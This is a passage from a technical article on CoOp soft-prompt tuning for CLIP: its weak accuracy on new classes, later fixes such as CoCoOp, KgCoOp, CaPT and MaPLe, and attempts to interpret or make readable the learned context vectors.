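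CoOp tends to lose the most accuracy on new classes in the datasets where it gains the most on base classes. On seven datasets, it gains more than 11 points on the base classes and loses at least 9 on the new ones. On ImageNet, Caltech101 and OxfordPets, both changes are under 5 points. Food101 is an exception, with losses on both base and new classes. This pattern fits the training loss, which rewards any context that separates the base classes and does not penalize one that makes the new classes harder to tell apart.

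A user who adds classes to a working system will usually want it to choose among old and new classes at once. When Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp this way, with a prompt trained on half of the classes, its accuracy averaged 65.55%, compared with 65.22% for zero-shot CLIP. A gain of 0.33 percentage points hardly justifies training a prompt for this purpose.

The new classes can also come from a different dataset. A CoOp prompt trained on all of ImageNet averages 63.88% on the other ten datasets. In Shu and colleagues' tests, "a photo of a" gets 63.58% on the same ten and the 80-prompt ensemble gets 64.59%, so the ImageNet prompt performs about as well as either. A prompt trained on a specialised dataset transfers much worse. With ResNet-50, one trained on the textures in DTD scores 33.41% on Flowers102, compared with 61.75% for the hand-written prompt.

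### Making the prompt depend on the image

Zhou and colleagues blamed the losses on CoOp's fixed context, which training fits to one particular set of classes. They argued that a context that changes with each image would depend less on those classes. CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) therefore adds a small network, the Meta-Net, that takes the image encoder's output x and produces one vector π(x) of 512 numbers. CoCoOp adds this vector to every context vector:

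v_m(x) = v_m + π(x)

Training adjusts the four context vectors and the Meta-Net together, a total of 34,816 values compared with 2,048 for CoOp. The extra values alone don't explain the result. A CoOp prompt with 60 context vectors, which has almost as many values, got 65.34% on ImageNet's new classes, lower than CoOp with four vectors.

CoCoOp averages 80.47% on base classes, 2.2 points below CoOp, and 71.69% on new classes, 8.5 points above it. It is still behind zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of seven datasets. On the altered ImageNet images, CoCoOp averages 59.91%, which is slightly better than CoOp and half a point above the ensemble.

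CoCoOp is slower than CoOp, however, because it has to run a new set of prompts, one for each class, through the text encoder for every image, while CoOp needs only one pass for a whole batch. Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp on one image at a time for only 10 epochs to save memory and time. Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, measured a training time of 160 milliseconds per image for CoCoOp and 6 for CoOp.

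In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (June 2025), Zhang, Wu and colleagues kept CoCoOp's Meta-Net but replaced its image input with one random noise vector, which they used for every image in training and testing. On average over the 11 datasets, this version beat the original CoCoOp on both base and new classes. This result casts doubt on the idea that the image is what helps in CoCoOp.

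The noise vector never changes, so after training the Meta-Net's output is constant. The finished prompt is four fixed vectors, the same kind of prompt that CoOp trains, and CoOp could in principle have found the same one. A prompt can therefore do as well as CoCoOp on new classes without varying with the image, and the benefit must come from how training arrives at the vectors.

Much of CoOp's failure on new classes may come from training for too long. CoOp usually trains for 200 epochs with 16 shots, while CoCoOp trained for 10. When Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary CoOp for 10 epochs, it scored 80.82% on base classes and 69.68% on new ones. Its new-class score was 6.5 points higher than the 2022 figure and 2 points below CoCoOp's. With the shorter training, CoOp beats zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of ImageNet, OxfordPets, Food101 and SUN397, the same four datasets where CoCoOp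 does. On average, though, it is still 4.5 points behind CLIP on new classes.

Extra information can still help a prompt, despite the result of the noise experiment. Zhang and colleagues also gave the Meta-Net the average image vector of each class, and this worked better than single images. This is impractical because it needs images of the new classes. A text vector made from the class name did almost as well and is available for any class. Their method, CaPT, uses this text vector to give each class its own context, including classes absent from training. CaPT also changes the loss so that training doesn't push similar base classes too far apart. With both changes, CoOp reaches 81.32% on base classes and 73.92% on new ones.

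### CoOp as the method to beat

The 2022 paper gave other researchers a clear problem to solve. CoOp was simple and its code was public, but its accuracy on new classes was 11 points lower than with no prompt training. Many later methods keep its frozen encoders and trained vectors and add something to preserve accuracy on new classes.

KgCoOp, by Yao and colleagues, adds a penalty to CoOp's loss on the squared distance between each class vector from the trained prompt and the one from "a photo of a [CLASS]", averaged over the classes. They chose it after noticing that CoOp's accuracy on new classes drops more when its class vectors move further from those of the hand-written prompt. Both the distance and the drop were largest on DTD. The penalty adds no measurable training time. MaPLe, also from 2023, trains vectors for the image encoder as well as the text encoder and links the two sets.

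The table puts these methods beside CoOp, with ViT-B/16 and 16 shots on all 11 datasets.

| Method | Base | New | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
| CoOp, 2022 figures | 82.69% | 63.22% | 71.66% |
| CoOp, 10 epochs | 80.82% | 69.68% | 74.84% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 75.83% |
| KgCoOp | 80.73% | 73.60% | 77.00% |
| CoOp with CaPT | 81.32% | 73.92% | 77.44% |
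| MaPLe | 82.28% | 75.14% | 78.55% |

Of the trained methods here, only MaPLe beats zero-shot CLIP on the new classes, and by less than a point. The others keep most of CoOp's gain on base classes and lose less accuracy than CoOp on new ones. The size of their improvement depends on which CoOp result they are compared with. On new classes, KgCoOp is 10.4 points ahead of the 2022 figure, 5.6 ahead of the 67.99% that Yao and colleagues report, and 3.9 ahead of CoOp trained for 10 epochs.

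Researchers were still working on the same weakness in 2026. Tonoy and colleagues use low-rank prompts, which build 16 context vectors from four underlying ones. Over seven datasets, their method scores 65.82% on new classes, compared with 63.32% for CoOp, and nearly the same on base classes (83.49% against 83.57%). With 4 shots the gain on new classes is larger, from 63.49% to 69.29%. In *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation*, Sang, Ma and colleagues (2026) pull each class vector towards descriptive phrases, such as "dense tree canopy" for forest. This raises new-class accuracy on EuroSAT from 56.3% to 60.6%, but makes almost no difference on OxfordPets, where the phrases come from a generic template.

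A technique from *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a much bigger effect when added to CoOp. On UCF101, new-class accuracy rises from 56.05% to 78.33%, while base-class accuracy falls from 84.69% to 82.04%. On DTD, new-class accuracy rises from 41.18% to 56.84%, still below CLIP's 59.90%. The comparison uses CoOp's 2022 scores, so a shorter training schedule might have produced part of the gain.

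CoOp's datasets, like its method, are still in use. *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the 11 datasets "the standard 11-dataset benchmark introduced by CoOp" and takes its tests on new classes, other datasets and altered images from the CoCoOp paper. *ProCAP* (Abbas, Daneshfar and Abdar, 2026) uses the same three tests for a method that lets image and text prompts adjust each other. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with published few-shot results from 74 papers and preprints. Its training images were drawn with CoOp's sampling code, which picks the same images that earlier papers used.

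Bensaid and colleagues found that a better model can matter more than a better method. Zero-shot classification with PE-Core-L, a newer and larger vision-language model, averages 83.8% on the 11 datasets, the same as the best 8-shot result they collected for CLIP with ViT-B/16.

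## What the learned vectors mean

A person can read "a satellite photo of" and see why it might help CLIP recognise satellite images. A CoOp prompt is often more accurate, but each of its context vectors is a list of 512 numbers, and it is not obvious what, if anything, they mean in words. Some researchers have tried to put trained prompts into words, and others have changed the training so that the prompt is readable from the start.

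A learned context vector need not correspond to any word. Ordinary text can use only the embeddings in CLIP's vocabulary, but gradient descent can move a context vector anywhere in the same 512-dimensional space. The loss depends only on how well the prompts classify the training images, so it has no term that keeps the vectors near words.

### The nearest words

Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entry closest to each trained vector by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. They did this for prompts of 16 vectors on five datasets. The table shows the first seven vectors on three of them, with the distances in brackets. Some entries are only pieces of words.

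| Vector | Food101 | OxfordPets | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lc (0.68) | tosc (2.60) | boxed (0.94) |
| 2 | enjoyed (0.53) | judge (1.26) | seed (1.05) |
| 3 | beh (0.54) | fluffy (1.61) | anna (0.81) |
| 4 | matches (0.56) | cart (1.40) | mountain (0.95) |
| 5 | nytimes (0.70) | harlan (2.29) | eldest (0.71) |
| 6 | prou (0.59) | paw (1.31) | pretty (0.88) |
| 7 | lower (0.54) | incase (1.22) | faces (0.79) |

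Zhou and colleagues consider a few of these words somewhat relevant: "enjoyed" for food, "fluffy" and "paw" for pets, and "pretty" for textures. But the words make little sense when read in order, and the relevant ones are not especially close to their vectors. For example, "fluffy" is further from its vector than "judge" and "cart" are from theirs. With 80 vectors, a few of the nearest words could be suitable by chance, and the paper does not list the nearest words of untrained vectors for comparison.

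The word nearest to a learned vector can also be far from it. The distances listed for OxfordPets range from 1.16 to 2.60, while a randomly initialized context vector has a length of about 0.45 (0.02 × √512). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the vectors might encode meanings outside the existing vocabulary, but they draw no firm conclusion, because a vector's meaning may have little to do with the word nearest to it.

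Another way to study a vector is to change it and measure the effect on accuracy. In *Nemesis*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) rescaled individual vectors in trained CoOp prompts or replaced them with random numbers. Shortening certain vectors raised accuracy, and lengthening them usually lowered it. This effect was more common with few training images, and on ImageNet, OxfordPets and Food101. Adding a penalty on vector length to CoOp's training raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.8 points with two shots and 0.4 with sixteen. Some of CoOp's vectors were evidently long enough to reduce accuracy, which a list of their nearest words would not show.

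### Vectors that start from "a photo of a"

When Zhou and colleagues initialized the context vectors with the embeddings of "a photo of a", the nearest words after training were mostly the same as at the start. This doesn't show that the trained prompt still means "a photo of a".

Every word is surrounded by a region of vectors that are closer to it than to any other word. A vector that starts at "photo" can move within that region, and a nearest-word lookup will still return "photo". But the text encoder receives the vector itself, and a small change in its input can grow through the layers. Training changes the vectors in small steps, so it may well find a good prompt before any vector gets closer to a different word.

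Training changes the vectors in ways that affect accuracy. With ResNet-50 and 16 shots, the version of CoOp that starts from "a photo of a" averages 72.65% on the 11 datasets. The words themselves average 56.0% with the same image encoder, according to Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*. Two prompts with mostly the same nearest words can therefore differ by more than 16 points in average accuracy.

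Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, took this further by choosing the nearest words in advance. They trained prompts for GPT-2, a language model, on five text classification tasks, and added a penalty for moving away from a chosen text:

loss = task loss + γ × (squared distance from the text's embeddings, divided by the prompt's length)

The 62 texts were random sentences and instructions for unrelated tasks. With γ = 0.01, the nearest words generally matched the chosen text almost perfectly, while accuracy fell by about 2% or less in relative terms. One prompt whose nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, about as well as a prompt trained without the penalty. Prompts held close to a true description of their task did no better than those held close to irrelevant text.

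These results only partly apply to CoOp. Khashabi and colleagues did not test CLIP, and they found it much harder to keep the nearest words fixed without losing accuracy when prompts had only four tokens, the length of "a photo of a". But the argument about regions applies to any vocabulary and prompt length.

### Words for the text encoder's output

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) analyses the class vectors instead of the context vectors. CLIP computes each class vector from a whole prompt, including the class name, so the results show how training changes CLIP's representation of a class such as "Annual Crop Land", but not what [V]_1 or [V]_2 means.

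Their method, PromptSpLiCE, works as follows.

1. Take the 10,000 most frequent words in the captions of LAION-400M, a large set of image-text pairs, and run each through CLIP's text encoder to get a word vector.
2. Subtract the average word vector from every word vector and class vector, and scale the results to length 1. CLIP's text vectors have a large component in common, which would otherwise hide the differences between them.
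3. Approximate each class vector z as a weighted sum of the word vectors c_j, by finding the weights a_j ≥ 0 that minimise ½‖Σ_j a_j c_j − z‖² + λ Σ_j a_j. The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second pushes most weights to zero.
4. Do this before and after training, and compare the words with the largest weights.

Kamiya and colleagues applied the method to CoOp on the 11 datasets, using ResNet-50, 16 shots and context vectors initialized from "a photo of a". On average, 1.6 of a class's top 10 words were still in the top 10 after training, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. The number that stayed was highest on OxfordPets (3.1) and lowest on EuroSAT (0.3). So the words for the output change a great deal, even though Zhou and colleagues found that, with the same initialization, the words nearest to the context vectors mostly stay the same.

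The new words are often puzzling. For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" drop from the top 10 to below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" rise from below rank 100 into the top 10. Other classes keep some sensible words. "2012 FIAT 500 Convertible" keeps "fiat" and "convertible" near the top, though "poles" and "typewriter" also rise. Food101's "tiramisu" keeps "desserts" and "cappuccino" but gains "spinach".

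Datasets whose word weights change more also tend to gain more accuracy. Kamiya and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights after scaling each to sum to 1. Its correlation with the accuracy gain is r = 0.64 over the 11 datasets (p = 0.035). They call this correlation exploratory, partly because it could be strongly influenced by EuroSAT, which gained 60.3 points over "a photo of a", more than any other dataset. The correlation also doesn't show that the new words cause the gain. If the starting prompt works badly on a dataset, training has to move the class vectors further to fix it, which alone could produce both a large gain and a large change in the weights.

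Kamiya and colleagues also offer a geometric reason why training might favour unexpected words. Suppose training could adjust the word weights directly. Write w_i for the rebuilt class vector at length 1, ‖u_i‖ for its length before scaling, and f for the image vector, also at length 1. The rate at which the loss changes with the weight of word j is then

(p_i − t_i)/(τ‖u_i‖) × [f·c_j − (w_i·f)(w_i·c_j)]

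The first factor is the prediction error from CoOp's gradient, divided by the extra length term. The bracket measures how far adding the word would turn the class vector towards the image. If c_j points the same way as w_i, the bracket is zero, because adding more of that word makes the class vector longer without turning it, and cosine similarity ignores length. Adding "farmland" may therefore have little effect on a class vector that already points towards farmland. But CoOp adjusts the context vectors, not these weights, so the formula is only a guide to what training might do.

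### Why a close match can still mislead

PromptSpLiCE reproduces the trained class vectors well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, but it needs about 450 words per class. The top 10 words are a small part of that mixture, and Kamiya and colleagues don't measure how much of the total weight those words account for or how well they would reproduce the vector by themselves.

The mixture is not unique either. There are far more words than dimensions, and many words have similar vectors, so quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same sum. A small change in the class vector can therefore shift most of the weight from one word to another with a similar vector, which changes the ranking a lot. Because weights can't be negative, the method also can't subtract an unwanted direction. It has to cancel that direction by adding a word that points the opposite way, and "baseman"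 could have entered the mixture like this without having anything to do with crops.

Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge that the turnover may come partly from this instability and partly from CoOp. Repeating the analysis on slightly altered class vectors would help separate the two, but they report no such test. The dictionary makes the problem worse because it contains misspellings and may have few words suited to satellite images. Kamiya and colleagues also tested only one configuration of CoOp.

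Even a cosine of 0.98 may not be close enough to preserve CLIP's predictions, which can depend on cosine differences of less than 0.02. Kamiya and colleagues don't report how well the rebuilt vectors classify images.

A more demanding test is to use the description as a prompt and see whether it works as well as the original. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, ran this test on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a second copy of the model to turn trained prompts into written task descriptions. Used as prompts, these descriptions kept 32% of the original prompts' performance on average, which was better than an earlier method. The text still lacked most of what made the trained prompts work.

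### Prompts designed to be readable

Some methods build readable concepts into training instead of interpreting a finished prompt. IntCoOp (Ghosal, Basu and colleagues, 2024) reserves one position in the prompt for an attribute of the image, such as "green" for a tree frog. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, supplies an attribute for each training image. A small network learns to predict the attribute's embedding from CLIP's image vector, so IntCoOp can fill the position for new images too. The other four context vectors are as unconstrained as CoOp's.

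With ViT-B/16 and 16 shots, IntCoOp averages 83.8% on base classes and 78.2% on new ones over ten datasets (all but DTD), compared with 83.0% and 65.4% for CoOp. It beats CoOp on the new classes of every dataset but scores slightly lower on the base classes of four, including ImageNet (75.99% against 76.47%). The CoOp figures are from 2022, and shorter training would improve them.

Readable attributes explain only part of IntCoOp's gain. IntCoOp also trains vectors inside the image encoder, and without them its average harmonic mean falls from 80.75% to 75.89%, compared with 73.40% for CoOp. To test the attributes, Ghosal and colleagues retrained IntCoOp with wrong ones, such as "green" for a cheese pizza. The harmonic mean on ImageNet dropped by 11 points to 63.27%, below zero-shot CLIP. Wrong attributes clearly hurt performance, but it is hard to tell how much the right ones help without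 a version that has none.

This test is still better evidence than the high cosine similarity that Ghosal and colleagues report between IntCoOp's predicted attributes and BLIP-2's words. IntCoOp's loss penalises distance from those words, so high similarity is expected. Khashabi and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to learn prompts that worked even though they were close to irrelevant text.

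The method of Sang and colleagues pulls CoOp's class vectors towards descriptive phrases and also mixes the phrases' own classification scores into the final answer. On EuroSAT, the full method raises the harmonic mean from 66.0% to 68.9%, but without the mixing it reaches only 66.3%. Most of the gain thus depends on using the phrases as extra prompts, not on making the trained prompt more like them. The comparison comes from a single run.

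Prompts made entirely of real words are easier to inspect than CoOp's vectors, and they can be used with a different model, whereas the vectors work only with the text encoder they were trained with. Jin and colleagues select prompts from a large pool of templates and written descriptions, concentrating in each round on the images that earlier rounds got wrong. With ResNet-50 and one shot, their method averages 63.8% on the 11 datasets, compared with 59.3% for CoOp. With 16 shots, it is still ahead on ImageNet, OxfordPets, Food101 and SUN397, but CoOp leads by 9 points on Flowers102 and 16 on EuroSAT. The final classifier combines up to 50 rounds of prompts, so a person can read each prompt but may struggle to see how together they produce a decision.

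*IPO* (Du, Sun and Snoek, 2024) uses a single readable prompt per dataset. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes new wordings based on earlier ones and their scores. With ViT-B/16 and 16 shots, IPO averages 79.92% accuracy on base classes, 2.8 points below CoOp, and 80.51% on new ones, 17.3 points above it. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained prompts for GPT-2 and also found that making them readable lowered performance. For CLIP, readable prompts seem to reduce accuracy mainly on the classes used in training, and real words may even help on new classes by making it harder to overfit.

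Even when a prompt is fluent, readers may not be able to tell why it works. IPO's one-shot prompt for EuroSAT begins "Analyze the [CLASS] vehicles in the satellite image", although the classes are types of land such as forest and river. With one shot, IPO still scores 82.13% on EuroSAT's new classes, 18 points more than zero-shot CLIP.
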